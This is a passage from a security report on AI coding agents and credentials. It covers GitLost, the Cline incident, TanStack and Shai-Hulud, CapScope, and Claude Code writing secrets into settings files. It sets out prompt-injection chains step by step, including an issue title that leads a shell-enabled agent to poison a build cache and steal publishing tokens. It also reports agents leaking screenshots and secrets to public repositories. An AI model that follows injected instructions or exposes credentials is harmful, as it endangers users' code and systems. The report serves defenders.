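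| Fine-grained personal token | Those the owner selects, within one account or organisation | Each permission set separately to none, read or write | The person |
| GitHub App installation token | Those an administrator selected for the app, or fewer if the program asks for fewer | Each permission set separately, or fewer on request | The app |

A classic token is the easiest to create but the worst choice for an agent. To let an agent read one private repository, a developer has to give it permission to read and write in all of them. With a fine-grained token, the developer can select that repository and allow only reading.

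Read-only access protects code from changes, but it stops a leak only if the agent needs the same token to publish. In the 2025 attack, the agent leaked the names by opening a pull request, which it couldn't have done with a read-only token. In GitLost, the agent's token was read-only, but this didn't prevent the leak because GitHub Agentic Workflows posted comments through a separate job.

Neither of the newer credential types cuts an agent off from the rest of GitHub. Haulos' *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access* points out that GitHub App credentials don't restrict access to public repositories, and argues that an agent could therefore leak data through any of them. It adds that personal tokens can allow an agent to create a new public repository and copy private material into it. A developer making a fine-grained token for an agent should leave out the permission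 to create repositories.

Limiting each session to one repository complements limiting each token to one repository. A model keeps what it has read during a session, so hostile text from a public project could still influence it an hour later, when the developer asks it to work on a private one. If the developer starts a new session with a different token for each repository, the session containing the hostile text never has access to the private code. If the developer switches tokens but keeps the session open, the model has both the hostile text and access to the private code.

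### GitLost with a one-repository token

If Noma's workflow had used a read-only token for the public repository alone, the model would still have followed the hidden request in the researchers' issue. But when its tool requested the file from the private repository, GitHub would have reported that no such repository exists, as it does for anyone without access. The agent's public reply would have contained the public README and perhaps a note that it couldn't find the other one. The restricted token would have prevented the leak however the request was worded, and whether or not the scanning job noticed it.

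The result is this clear because the workflow's repository was public, so a token for it gave access to very little that wasn't already public. A Hacker News commenter made the same argument about the 2025 attack, which relied on a token with access to the user's whole account.

Some jobs do need more than one repository. An agent that answers questions about a public product might consult a private repository of design notes. If the organisation has 120 private repositories and the agent needs two, a narrow token reduces the number at risk from 120 to 2. The potential harm probably falls by less than that factor of 60, because a team is likely to connect the agent to the repositories with the most useful information. For this case, MCP Directory advises requiring a person's approval before a workflow that strangers can start reads private repositories.

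The Azure DevOps case is harder to fix by narrowing the token, because Azure DevOps has traditionally limited personal tokens by type of work, such as reading code, and not by repository. An agent with a developer's code-reading token can read all the code that the developer can read in that organisation. To restrict the agent to one repository, an administrator has to create a separate account for it and give that account permission on only that repository.

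### Giving the agent an account of its own

An agent can act on a service through delegated access or a machine identity. With delegated access, as in the Azure DevOps case, the agent uses its user's login, and the service can't easily tell the agent from the user. With a machine identity, the agent has its own account, which might be a GitHub App or a service account (an ordinary account that no person uses).

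| | Agent borrows the developer's login | Agent has its own account or app |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Everything the developer can do, unless a narrower token restricts it | Whatever an administrator grants, narrow or broad |
| Logs | Entries under the developer's name | Entries under the agent's name |
| Revocation | May lock the developer out as well | An administrator can disable the agent alone |
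| Review of its changes | Count as the developer's own | Count as another author's, so the developer can approve them |

According to Datadog Security Labs, GitHub's audit log records the account name, network address and token type when somebody accesses a private repository. If an agent uses the developer's command-line login, its entries may look the same as the developer's own. It's normal for a developer to read a dozen private repositories in a day, but suspicious for an issue-answering app to read one for the first time, and MCP Directory recommends an alert for this. After a breach at GitHub in May 2026, the security company Sophos searched 30 days of its own GitHub audit logs for unusual activity involving tokens, secrets and downloads. Such a search is much easier if agents have their own account names.

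An administrator who suspects an agent with its own app can suspend the app within a minute and investigate afterwards. If the agent shares the developer's login, revoking its access also interrupts the developer, which may make the administrator hesitate.

A coding agent that uses a developer's login can leak data even without an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) reports that Glow Labs found over 13,000 internal images from developers at more than 300 organisations. GitHub accepts image uploads for pull requests only through the browser, and coding agents work from the command line, so some agents posted screenshots for reviewers in public repositories instead. In 93% of cases the images were in repositories that employees had created under their own usernames. At one manufacturer with over 100,000 employees,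 an agent created a public repository in a developer's personal account and posted screenshots of a utility company's billing records. The security team didn't notice because the repository was outside the company's GitHub organisation.

An agent with an app token for one company repository couldn't have created a repository in the developer's personal account, which was the most common route in Glow Labs' findings. The token wouldn't have stopped an agent from finding another website that accepts images without a login, and these agents were evidently resourceful. About a third of the affected organisations had developers running an open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews, and at several large ones the developer's agent had found the tool by itself.

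### How a separate account complicates review

Giving an agent its own account creates a problem with code review. GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests. If an agent opens a pull request with the developer's login, the developer counts as the author, so a colleague has to approve the change. But if the agent has its own account, the agent counts as the author, and the developer who wrote the prompt can approve the change. One person has then both requested and approved it, although the project's rules were meant to involve two people.

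GitHub dealt with this for its Copilot agent by not counting the approval of the person who asked for the change towards the required number. An organisation that builds its own agent needs an equivalent rule, or a rule that changes from agents require two approvals.

If an agent borrows a developer's login and its tools permit approvals, text in a pull request could steer it into approving that pull request in the developer's name. A separate account removes this risk only if the organisation doesn't count the agent's approvals.

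### Products and standards for agent identity

Standards bodies and vendors have worked on a middle course, in which the agent acts for a user but under its own name. OAuth token exchange, an internet standard from 2020, allows a token to name both the user and the program acting for them. A service that receives such a token can log both names and apply limits to each. Both sides have to support the standard, however, and a service that checks only the user's name will treat the agent as the user.

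In 2025, Microsoft announced Entra Agent ID, which gives agents their own entries in a company's directory, alongside its employees. On GitHub, agents usually get their own identity through a GitHub App, as with the agent Aradhyula describes. GitHub Agentic Workflows goes further and keeps GitHub credentials away from the model altogether. Haulos reads that design as a sign that GitHub itself thinks agents shouldn't hold its tokens.

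All of these let an administrator name an agent and limit what it can do, but the administrator still has to choose the limits. In GitLost the agent used a token configured specially for it, not the developer's everyday login. The critics say the token was a personal one belonging to the researchers, so it wasn't strictly a machine identity. Replacing it with a GitHub App installed on all the organisation's repositories would have improved the logs, because the unexpected read would have appeared under the app's name, but the private file would have become public just as quickly. According to Kiteworks, the agent did nothing that it "wasn't authorized to do".

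A separate identity can increase an agent's access. Teams often share one app among several workflows, and the app then needs every permission that any of them needs. If ten workflows each need a different private repository, the shared app can read all ten, so the workflow that answers public issues can read nine it doesn't need. Teams can avoid this by giving each workflow its own app, or by keeping the shared app and having each workflow request a token for one repository, which GitHub permits. The second option works only if the agents can't reach the app's private key.

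### Separate permissions for each step of a task

Even a one-repository token gives every part of a job the same access. A team at Peking University tested what happens when each step gets its own permissions. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, built a system called CapScope for jobs that a main agent divides among several sub-agents. It works as follows:

1. Before any agent opens a file, a model sees only the developer's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts which files and commands the job will need.
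2. Ordinary code turns the prediction into an upper limit and stores it where no agent can change it.
3. When the main agent hands out a subtask, the sub-agent gets permissions for that subtask, which can't exceed the upper limit.
4. The program around the model checks every action against the permissions of the agent that requested it.

For example, a sub-agent that runs the tests doesn't need to edit source code. If the test output contains a hostile instruction to replace a signing key, CapScope blocks the edit. The sub-agent that repairs the bug can still edit files.

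The experiment used five small Python projects, each with one bug and a failing test. The researchers planted the same hostile instruction in one of five places: the README, a file of standing instructions that agents load automatically (AGENTS.md), a file of reusable instructions called a skill, a comment in the source code, or the test output. The instruction was to do something that would be reasonable in another job, such as running a script from the project or writing to a file. They ran each combination of project and location three times in each of four setups, for 300 runs in total (75 per setup), all with one model, qwen3.5-flash.

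| Setup | Injected action took effect | Repair succeeded | Mean time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope, with separate permissions per agent | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The fixed list, which blocked things like .env files and obviously destructive commands, did almost nothing to stop the injected actions because they were ordinary project work. The shared policy did better because it removed permissions the task didn't need. But the repair required source edits, so the policy also allowed them for the agent reading the hostile text.

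CapScope didn't make the model less likely to attempt the injected action. The model attempted it in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs, and CapScope blocked all but three of those attempts. All three successful injections were in AGENTS.md, which was also the most effective place for an injection under the shared policy, with 11 successes in 15 runs. Bouras and colleagues note that an attack can still succeed if a sub-agent has wider permissions than its subtask needs, or if the hostile text influences which permissions the main agent requests for it.

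CapScope completed only four fewer repairs than the unrestricted setup, and as many as the shared policy. Two of its seven failures happened because the initial prediction left out a permission the repair needed. In two others, a sub-agent without edit permission found the right fix, but the fix never reached the sub-agent that could apply it. The last three had working code but ran out of time. The slowdown was larger, as CapScope took more than twice as long on average as the unrestricted setup. Part of the extra time came from agents repeating a blocked request, which they did in 27 of the 34 runs where the model attempted the attack. The experiment had no human user who could have stopped them.

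These results come from five small repairs and a single model, so the exact rates won't carry over to other work. Even if the 75 runs were fully independent, three successes would be compatible with a true rate of about 11%. But chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 33 and 3. Bouras and colleagues also state that CapScope doesn't protect confidentiality. Every setup let the agents read the whole project, and the experiment counted unwanted actions, not leaked data. The experiment supports dividing permissions among agents in general, but it doesn't measure how well that would prevent something like GitLost.

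The same idea could apply to GitHub tokens. One agent could read public issues with a token for the public repository, and pass a short summary to another agent that can read private code but can't post publicly. The summary might still carry the hostile request, as Bouras and colleagues saw with subtasks, so the protection depends on the second agent being unable to post publicly.

### When private code is what the attacker wants

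The strongest objection to limiting an agent's token is that the agent must still be able to read the repository it works on, and for many companies that code is worth more than any password. In May 2026, GitHub lost internal repositories after an employee's device ran a poisoned extension for the VS Code editor. GitHub said in a statement, reproduced by enggist, that the attacker's claim of about 3,800 repositories was "directionally consistent" with its investigation. A narrow token for the employee's agent would probably have made no difference, because this kind of malicious code doesn't need the agent.

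Stolen code can also give attackers access to other systems, because private repositories often contain working secrets, as those exposed after the Nx theft did. Keeping secrets out of code reduces this risk, but a theft would still expose the code and any customer data stored with it.

How much a one-repository token helps against an injection depends on who wrote the hostile text. If an attacker posts it in a public issue, as in GitLost, the token exposes almost nothing private. An attacker who puts it in a pull request in a private project can usually read that repository already, so a reviewer's agent limited to that repository gives them nothing new to read. An agent with the reviewer's full access might expose dozens of other projects. Even with the limited token, the attacker could use the agent to act in the reviewer's name.

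The objection holds in full when an agent works on a private repository and reads hostile text from outside, such as a web page or package documentation. The attacker may have no access to the repository, but the agent needs it. A narrow token limits the loss to that repository. This greatly helps a company with hundreds of repositories of similar value, but does little for one that keeps its whole product in a single repository. That company would have to restrict what the agent reads from outside or where it can send data.

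## The Cline incident of February 2026: a publishing token within reach of an issue-reading agent

A narrow token limits what an agent can do directly, but other jobs on the same build server may hold stronger secrets. In February 2026 somebody used a stolen npm token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source AI coding tool whose makers had recently announced five million installs. The attacker probably got in through an agent that sorted the project's incoming issues. The agent's GitHub token couldn't change code and its job never received the npm token, but that job could write to a cache read by a release job that did have the npm token.

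### Jobs, secrets and the shared cache

A build server automatically does a project's routine work, such as running tests and publishing releases. On GitHub Actions, maintainers describe this work in workflow files (Gerst, 2026, *Attacking and Defending GitHub Actions*). Each file lists the events that start the workflow, such as a push of new code, and the jobs to run. Each job is made up of steps, many of which are shell commands.

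GitHub normally runs each job on a fresh machine, which it then discards. Maintainers store secrets in GitHub's settings, and the workflow file determines which ones each job receives. A job that sorts issues therefore doesn't need the token that publishes releases, and hostile code in that job can't simply read the publishing job's secrets.

The cache weakens this separation. Most jobs download the same packages, so GitHub lets them save the packages and reuse them in later runs. According to trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted*, GitHub separates caches by branch, not by how much privilege each job has. Two jobs on the main branch therefore share a cache even if one handles strangers' text and the other holds publishing tokens. Later jobs run code from the cached packages, so a job that can change the cache can run code inside a more privileged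 one.

### From an issue title to the publishing tokens

Cline's maintainers added the issue-sorting workflow on 21 December 2025. It started Claude whenever anyone opened an issue and let Claude run shell commands. *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account (Rizwan, 2026), says the workflow could read the repository and write to issues but couldn't push code. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan) found that the workflow put the issue's title directly into the model's prompt. The only secret he considered directly exposed in that job was the Anthropic API key that paid for the model.

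He described how an attacker could get from there to the publishing tokens:

1. The attacker opens an issue with an instruction hidden in its title.
2. The agent follows the instruction and installs a package that runs the attacker's code on the build machine.
3. That code replaces packages in the shared cache with altered copies.
4. The nightly release job, which starts at about 02:00 UTC, loads the altered packages and runs the attacker's code.
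5. The code reads three publishing tokens that the nightly job holds, one for npm and two for the marketplaces that distribute Cline's editor extension.

Khan tried the injection in a copy of the repository with his own API key, and the model, Claude Opus 4.5, complied every time. The agent's job had no permission to delete cache entries, but GitHub automatically removes old entries when a cache exceeds its size limit. An attacker could exploit that to make room for altered entries.

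A maintainer who checked the issue-sorting workflow for caching might have missed the danger. Willison describes the two workflows as using the same cache key, but Khan and Rizwan both point out that a workflow could reach the cache even if it didn't use caching itself.

Cline had separated its production releases from its nightly ones, and only the nightly job loaded the cache. This made little difference because the nightly tokens could also publish production releases. The two extension marketplaces tie a token to a publisher, and the same publisher released both versions of Cline's extension. npm allows a token limited to a single package, but that limit would not have separated Cline's nightly and production command-line tools, which were versions of the same package.

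### The npm token that Cline failed to revoke

Khan reported the problem privately more than five weeks before he made it public.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw through GitHub and by email. Further messages on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February get no substantive reply |
| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly job fails in ways that Khan later recognises as signs of a poisoned cache |
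| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings. Within 30 minutes Cline removes the workflow and starts replacing its tokens |
| 10 February | An anonymous sender tells Khan they have working npm and OpenVSX tokens for Cline, and Khan passes this on |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that all earlier publishing tokens are invalid |
| 17 February, 03:26 Pacific time | Somebody uses the old npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool |
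| 17 February, by 11:30 Pacific time | Cline publishes a clean version and marks 2.3.0 as deprecated. It revokes the token the same day |

Cline replaced both marketplace tokens on 9 February, but for npm it deleted the wrong token. Its staff then checked npm's organisation-wide token page, which showed no active tokens, but that page didn't list the exposed token. The token therefore stayed valid for eight days after the public disclosure and 47 days after Khan's first report. Cline now requires staff to test that the credential itself no longer works.

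Version 2.3.0 was on npm for about eight hours. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* reports that the security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time. Fewer people may have been affected, since automated systems also download packages. The release changed only the version number and added a script that installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that he considered the overall impact low, because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the script didn't start the agent's background service.

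The impact was low largely because of the payload the attacker chose. With the same token, the attacker could have published a script that stole secrets, as the Nx attacker did. The editor extension may also have been at risk for about a week. If the anonymous sender was telling the truth and the theft happened around 31 January, a stranger had the OpenVSX token until 9 February. Cline compared every release from 21 December to 17 February with its source code or build records and found only the one unauthorised version.

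Nobody has shown conclusively how the thief got the npm token. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an independent investigation, concludes that the attacker found Khan's test material before he published his findings and used it against the issue-sorting agent. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says the exact method has not been publicly confirmed, and Khan calls the agent only the most obvious path. The failed nightly jobs fit the investigation's explanation well, so the verdicts below assume it.

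### What would have broken the chain

Cline already had two of the protections that people usually recommend, and neither affected the outcome.

| Practice | Did Cline have it? | Effect on the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access to the code for the agent | Yes | Unchanged |
| Publishing tokens kept in a separate job | Yes | Unchanged, because the jobs shared a cache |
| No shared cache in jobs that hold publishing tokens | For production releases only | Prevented |
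| A separate package and token for nightly releases | No | Reduced to people who install nightly versions |
| A person's approval before the nightly job gets its secrets | For production releases only | Probably unchanged |
| Publishing through OIDC federation, with no stored npm token | No | Prevented |

Removing the cache from release jobs has the smallest drawback of these changes. It makes each release a few minutes slower, and Khan argues that the integrity of a release matters more than the time saved. Cline removed caching from every workflow that handles publishing credentials.

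If Cline had published its nightly versions as a separate package, the attacker would still have stolen a token, but npm would have rejected that token for publishing the main package. Fewer people install nightly versions, so fewer would have been exposed.

GitHub lets a project keep secrets in a protected environment, which withholds them from a job until a chosen person approves it. Requiring approval for Cline's nightly releases would have given limited protection. The reviewer would have seen genuine source code, because the altered packages were in the cache and not in the repository. A person who has to approve the same job every night is also unlikely to examine it closely. Cline did require a maintainer's approval for production releases, but the nightly token let the attacker publish one without it.

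Cline could also have prevented the attack by giving the agent fewer tools. Without a shell, Claude might still have followed the instructions in the issue title, but it couldn't have installed the attacker's package. Rizwan says that giving a shell on a build server to a model that reads untrusted text is like giving one to every GitHub user. Cline removed its AI triage workflows and says any replacement will be read-only, with no shell.

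### Publishing without a stored token

npm calls its version of OIDC federation trusted publishing. As Datadog Security Labs explains, a maintainer registers a particular repository and workflow as the publisher of a package, and npm gives only that workflow a short-lived publishing credential. The project has no permanent npm token for anybody to steal or forget to revoke.

If Cline had used trusted publishing, the attacker would have had no publishing token to use on 17 February, about two weeks after the nightly job showed signs of tampering. As Plate points out, a project also has to turn off publishing with ordinary tokens, or a forgotten one will still work. Cline has now adopted trusted publishing and turned off publishing with ordinary tokens.

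As with the stolen Nx tokens, however, this protection works only if the attacker waits. The hostile code was running inside the nightly job, and with trusted publishing that job would have been allowed to request a credential from npm. The attacker could have published from inside the job that night. Three months later, another attacker did this to TanStack, a group of open-source JavaScript libraries.

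On 11 May 2026, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages. According to TanStack's *Postmortem* (Linsley, 2026), nobody stole an npm token. The attack began with a pull request from outside the project. A TanStack workflow ran its code with access to the main branch's cache, and the code planted an altered set of packages there. Hours later, the release workflow loaded them. According to the security company Rapid7, the hostile code then took the job's OIDC token, the signed statement that npm accepts, from the build machine's memory and published through TanStack's genuine trusted-publisher setup.

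The attacker obtained a short-lived publishing token on the build server. The token's short lifetime didn't limit the harm, because the whole publishing run took six minutes. npm's repository binding didn't help either, because the request came from the right repository. Appwrite's account of the case notes that any code in a job that is allowed to request an OIDC token can publish.

Trusted publishing still helped TanStack, because the attacker's access ended with the job and left no permanent token to find and revoke. It did not prevent the malicious releases, however, and made them look more trustworthy. npm packages can carry an attestation, a signed record of the workflow that built them. Plate advises users to watch for packages that suddenly lack one, which can reveal a release made with a stolen token. But the malicious TanStack versions had valid attestations because the project's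 real workflow had produced them.

A project can reduce this risk by splitting its release job in two. The first job installs packages, builds and runs the tests, with no permission to request an OIDC token. The second installs nothing and only publishes the finished files. Hostile code in the first job could still make the release malicious by altering those files, but the attacker couldn't publish extra versions or packages at will, the way the TanStack attacker did.

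### GitHub's changes to the cache

TanStack stopped using a cache for its releases straight after the attack. In June, GitHub (2026) released a new version of its standard step for fetching code, which by default blocks common ways of running strangers' pull requests with a project's full privileges. This probably would have prevented the start of the TanStack attack in a project that had upgraded. It wouldn't have helped Cline, where the agent itself installed the hostile package.

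The second change would have helped both. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced that workflows now get only read access to the main branch's cache if people without write access can start them. trackr.live lists the events that keep write access, and opening an issue is not among them. Under this rule, an injected agent like Cline's could still run hostile code, but couldn't pass it to the release job through the cache.

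Scheduled workflows keep write access, so a team that runs its agent once a night over the day's new issues, instead of each time one arrives, may still have the weakness that Cline had. trackr.live adds that GitHub's announcement doesn't mention GitHub Enterprise Server, the edition that companies run on their own machines. GitHub's audit log also doesn't record who creates a cache entry, so a security team that checks only that log won't see the most important step of the attack.

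### The Shai-Hulud worms

TanStack was one target of a family of self-spreading malicious packages called Shai-Hulud, which the security company Akamai traces to September 2025. The first version stole an npm publishing token, added its own code to every package the token could publish, and republished them. Each infected package could then infect more developers. Narrower tokens would have slowed this down a lot, because a token for one package would have let the worm infect only that package. Akamai says every wave before May 2026 began with a stolen credential, while the May wave began with the flawed workflow. A group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for the May wave and, according to GitGuardian (2026), released the source code that month.

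A new variant appeared on 4 August 2026, starting with the package keyv, and reportedly infected more than 800 packages in just under 15 hours. GitGuardian compared the places where this variant looks for secrets on a machine with those in the published source code.

| System | Published version | August 2026 variant |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | 89 | 290 |
| Windows | 12 | 50 |
| macOS | 88 | 129 |
| Total | 189 | 469 |

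Each operating system has its own list, so no single machine has all 469 places. Linux accounts for 201 of the 280 additions. Some of the additions are there because the variant now also searches other users' folders when it has enough privilege. Others are the settings of particular programs, including the AI agents Cursor, OpenClaw, Codex, OpenCode, Gemini and Hermes. The worm also plants itself in the configuration of Claude and VS Code to remain on the machine.

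The longer list gives developers less reason to move secrets from a well-known file to a less obvious one, because an attacker can easily add another location to the list.

Trusted publishing removes one of these risks from a developer's laptop, because the laptop no longer needs a token that can publish packages. But the worm also targets build servers, and GitGuardian says attackers have adopted OIDC publishing and attestations in response to stronger defences. GitGuardian doesn't say how many of the August packages were published that way. The August variant relied on scripts that run during package installation, which npm has disabled by default since version 12. Developers who had updated npm and kept that default had a defence that didn't depend on where their secrets were.

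### The same weakness in the vendors' own repositories

Cline built its agent workflow with a ready-made component from Anthropic but loosened the settings, letting any GitHub user start the agent and giving the agent a shell. Elad Meged of Novee Security showed at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 that projects could be exposed without such changes. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, reports that Meged took build secrets from repositories belonging to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which were running their own agents in the default configuration. According to Underhill (2026), in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*, a single untrusted GitHub issue could be enough to compromise an automated workflow.

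Hidden instructions in an issue could make Claude Code run code on the build machine and potentially expose tokens. SC Media also describes a later flaw that let an attacker send data out through requests to a repository on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A flaw in Google's Gemini CLI received a severity score of 10, the highest possible.

Another researcher, Aonan Guan, had already stolen API keys and tokens through Anthropic's, Google's and Microsoft's GitHub Actions agents. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that all three companies paid him but published no advisories, so users of older versions may not have known they needed to update.

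The risky configuration had probably spread well beyond these repositories. Many projects start from a vendor's defaults, and Khan notes that Aikido Security had publicly described the same pattern he found at Cline. It is harder to know how many projects kept the unsafe settings, because some will have tightened them. Attackers can search for the rest automatically. trackr.live reports that in late February 2026 a scanner searched public repositories for workflows that, like TanStack's, ran strangers' pull requests with the project's privileges.

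## Secrets found in published Claude Code settings files: what a secret manager changes

In November 2026 Apiiro, an application security company, described a leak that, unlike the Cline theft, needed no attacker. Claude Code had written passwords, tokens and keys into a settings file, which ended up in public GitHub repositories along with the code. Apiiro found 2,539 exposed secrets in 1,994 repositories.

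### How a password gets into the file

Claude Code asks the developer for permission before it runs most shell commands. If the developer answers "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves a rule that allows the command in future. The rule goes into the project's .claude/settings.local.json file. Some rules are patterns, such as any command that begins with "npm test". Others allow one exact command, which Claude Code saves in full as plain text, including any password in it.

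Suppose the agent needs to check a table in the project's database. It proposes a command containing the database password, which it found in a project file or in the developer's message. The developer has approved five similar commands that morning and chooses not to be asked again. That choice saves the command, including the password, in the settings file, where it stays after the job is finished. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* points out that developers who face too many prompts may stop checking each command, and that they are also the most likely to choose not to be asked again.

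According to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*, Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 models and attributes it to Claude Code, not to the model. Other agents behave similarly. Apiiro also found secrets in agents' memory files, saved chats and the auto-approval settings of GitHub's Copilot.

### Why the ignore rule didn't keep it private

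Anthropic intended the file to stay on the developer's computer. When Claude Code first creates the file in a git repository, it adds it to the developer's personal ignore list, so git (the program that records changes to code) leaves it out of commits. But that list isn't copied to other computers with the project.

Apiiro names three gaps: a folder that becomes a repository later, a copy of the project on another machine, and a file that somebody has already committed. A beginner can easily run into the first by starting Claude Code in an empty folder and turning it into a repository only after a week of work. The third exists because git's ignore rules apply only to untracked files.

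Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, argued in a Hacker News reply on 7 November that people must have created the exposed copies by hand and checked them in, since Claude Code excludes the file from version control when creating it. The evidence only partly fits this. Of the 1,105 repositories with a real secret that Apiiro traced, 539 had a commit that changed the file and listed Claude as co-author. So the agent took part in about half the cases, though perhaps because a developer told it to commit everything. According to Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026), GitGuardian reviewed about 3,000 occurrences and found every secret in a rule of exactly the form that the permission prompt writes. That is good evidence that Claude Code wrote the rules, but somebody could still have copied the file into another project.

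Reed (2026) concludes in *SecBlog Weekly 011* that neither side's data establishes how each copy reached GitHub. He also discloses that he uses Claude Code to produce the newsletter.

GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* recommends adding the settings file's name to each project's ignore list, then adding a server rule that rejects any upload containing the file. The rule checks only newly added files, so a team has to remove existing copies first. If an administrator sets the rule for a whole group, it applies only to projects created afterwards.

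### Why the scanners missed many of them

Secret scanners mostly look for known formats, such as the fixed prefix of a GitHub token or a long random string. They can miss a password that a person chose and typed after an option in a database command, because it looks like any other word. Apiiro ran two popular scanners on the 1,122 settings files in which it had found a real secret. Gitleaks flagged 564, TruffleHog flagged 643, and both missed 215.

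The two tools' results therefore overlap on only 300 of the files. A team that ran both would have flagged 81% of the files, compared with 50% or 57% for one tool. The 81% may be too high a measure of protection, because a scanner can flag a file for one secret and miss another in the same file.

Cherny recommended the secret scanning that GitHub and other hosts provide. It should catch most tokens with a recognisable format, but it is weakest on database passwords, which made up a large part of what leaked.

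### How much leaked, by three counts

Three companies have searched for secrets in these files, each in a different place or over a different period.

| Search | Where it looked | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Lakera, April 2026 | About 46,500 packages on npm | 428 settings files, 33 of them with live credentials |
| Apiiro, 1 to 3 November 2026 | Current copies of the file on public GitHub | 104,185 copies, of which 1,122 held 1,379 distinct secrets |
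| Apiiro, wider search | The same, plus older versions, shared settings files and saved agent transcripts | 2,539 distinct secrets in 1,994 repositories |
| GitGuardian, January 2025 to 7 November 2026 | Everything uploaded to public GitHub in that period | 31,088 distinct credentials in 23,276 projects, of which 5,343 worked when found |

The 1,379 secrets are part of the 2,539. About 1% of the copies on GitHub contained a secret. The rate on npm was nearly 8%, according to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026), but Lakera's sample was small. Publishing to npm also bypasses the protection Anthropic relied on, because the contents of an npm package depend on files in the project, not on a developer's personal git settings. Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* warns that a project published as an npm package may well include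 the file.

Apiiro counted a value as a real secret if an AI reviewer agreed and the value either had a known provider's format or was a password next to a public server address. It didn't test any of them, though one organisation confirmed that its key was live. More than a third of the 1,379 secrets gave direct access to a database, including 379 database passwords and 122 administrative keys for Supabase, a hosted database service. Another 43 were logins for public servers, and 23 were AWS keys. Most owners were individuals, but Apiiro identified 63 organisations. One secret was the owner password for a medical-records application's database.

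GitGuardian's total is about twelve times Apiiro's. It seems to be larger mainly because it includes files that people have since deleted. GitGuardian confirmed that 17% of its credentials worked when it found them. Some of the others may have worked too, since nobody can check some kinds of secret without logging in to a private system.

GitGuardian also found that leaks fell 92%, from a peak of 12,535 in April 2026 to 959 in October. It says it doesn't know why and that Anthropic would have to explain the drop. The cause remained, since Apiiro could still reproduce the behaviour with models released in September. Deleting a file also doesn't undo a leak. One Cloudflare token appeared in 559 versions of a single public Docker image, a packaged program that anyone can download.

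### What Anthropic has changed

Users had been reporting the problem on GitHub since August 2025. Reed relays Apiiro's account that Anthropic answered none of four earlier reports and that three of them closed automatically. Cherny replied in November that Claude Code had historically not removed secrets but that "we are looking into what we can do to prevent this". He said the team would try basic secret scanning and having auto mode catch such commands. On 10 November these were still plans, and Reed reported no released fix.

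Cherny also advised developers to use auto mode, in which a classifier (a model that judges whether an action is safe) replaces most permission prompts. When a reader pointed out that auto mode could expose secrets in the same way, he agreed. Auto mode should reduce the number of saved rules because it prompts less often, but a password in a command that does trigger a prompt could still end up in the file.

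Until there is a fix, Apiiro advises writing commands with a variable name in place of the secret. The shell fills in the password only when the command runs, so the saved rule contains only the name. Apiiro also suggests approving patterns instead of exact commands, but a rule that allows every script in a project also allows a script that a prompt-injected agent has just edited. Anthropic accepts this risk for some patterns, but auto mode drops saved rules known to allow arbitrary code.

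### Do coding agents leak more secrets than people?

The settings files are a small part of a larger problem. In its *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, 34% more than the year before. Commits grew by 43%, so secrets per commit fell by about 6%.

Configuration files for MCP servers contained 24,008 distinct secrets, under a tenth of a percent of the yearly total, and 2,117 of them were valid. GitGuardian partly blames popular setup guides, which tell developers to paste API keys straight into these files.

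The most quoted figure is that commits made with Claude Code had a leak rate of 3.2%, compared with 1.5% for all public commits. These rates are probably the number of secrets per 100 commits rather than the share of commits that leak, so a commit with five secrets would count five times. GitGuardian's chart shows secrets per 1,000 commits, and dividing 28.65 million secrets by the year's 1.94 billion commits gives 1.5%.

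The comparison can't show that Claude Code causes the difference. Suppose a developer writes 400 lines that include one secret. If she splits them into four commits, 25% of her commits contain a secret. If an agent puts the same 400 lines into one commit, the rate is 100%, although the leak is identical. Larger commits could explain some or all of the gap.

The projects may differ as well. People who use a coding agent may be more likely to build software that calls AI services, and leaked keys for such services rose by 81% in 2025. They may also be newer to programming. But an agent could well add leaks itself by copying a key from one file to another. To separate these effects, researchers would have to compare the same developers on similar projects with and without the agent, and count secrets per line of code.

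GitGuardian adds that developers decide what to accept and upload, so the figure doesn't simply reflect a failure of the tool. This concerns responsibility more than cause, since a developer can approve a commit without noticing a secret the agent put there.

Owners are slow to revoke leaked secrets. Of the secrets GitGuardian found to be valid in 2022, 64% still worked in January 2026, down from nearly 70% a year earlier. Truffle Security found that 81% of the keys it reported last year still worked six months afterwards. It has now started a programme in which sixteen issuers, including Hugging Face and Twilio, revoke leaked keys without relying on the owner.

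### One database password in a .env file

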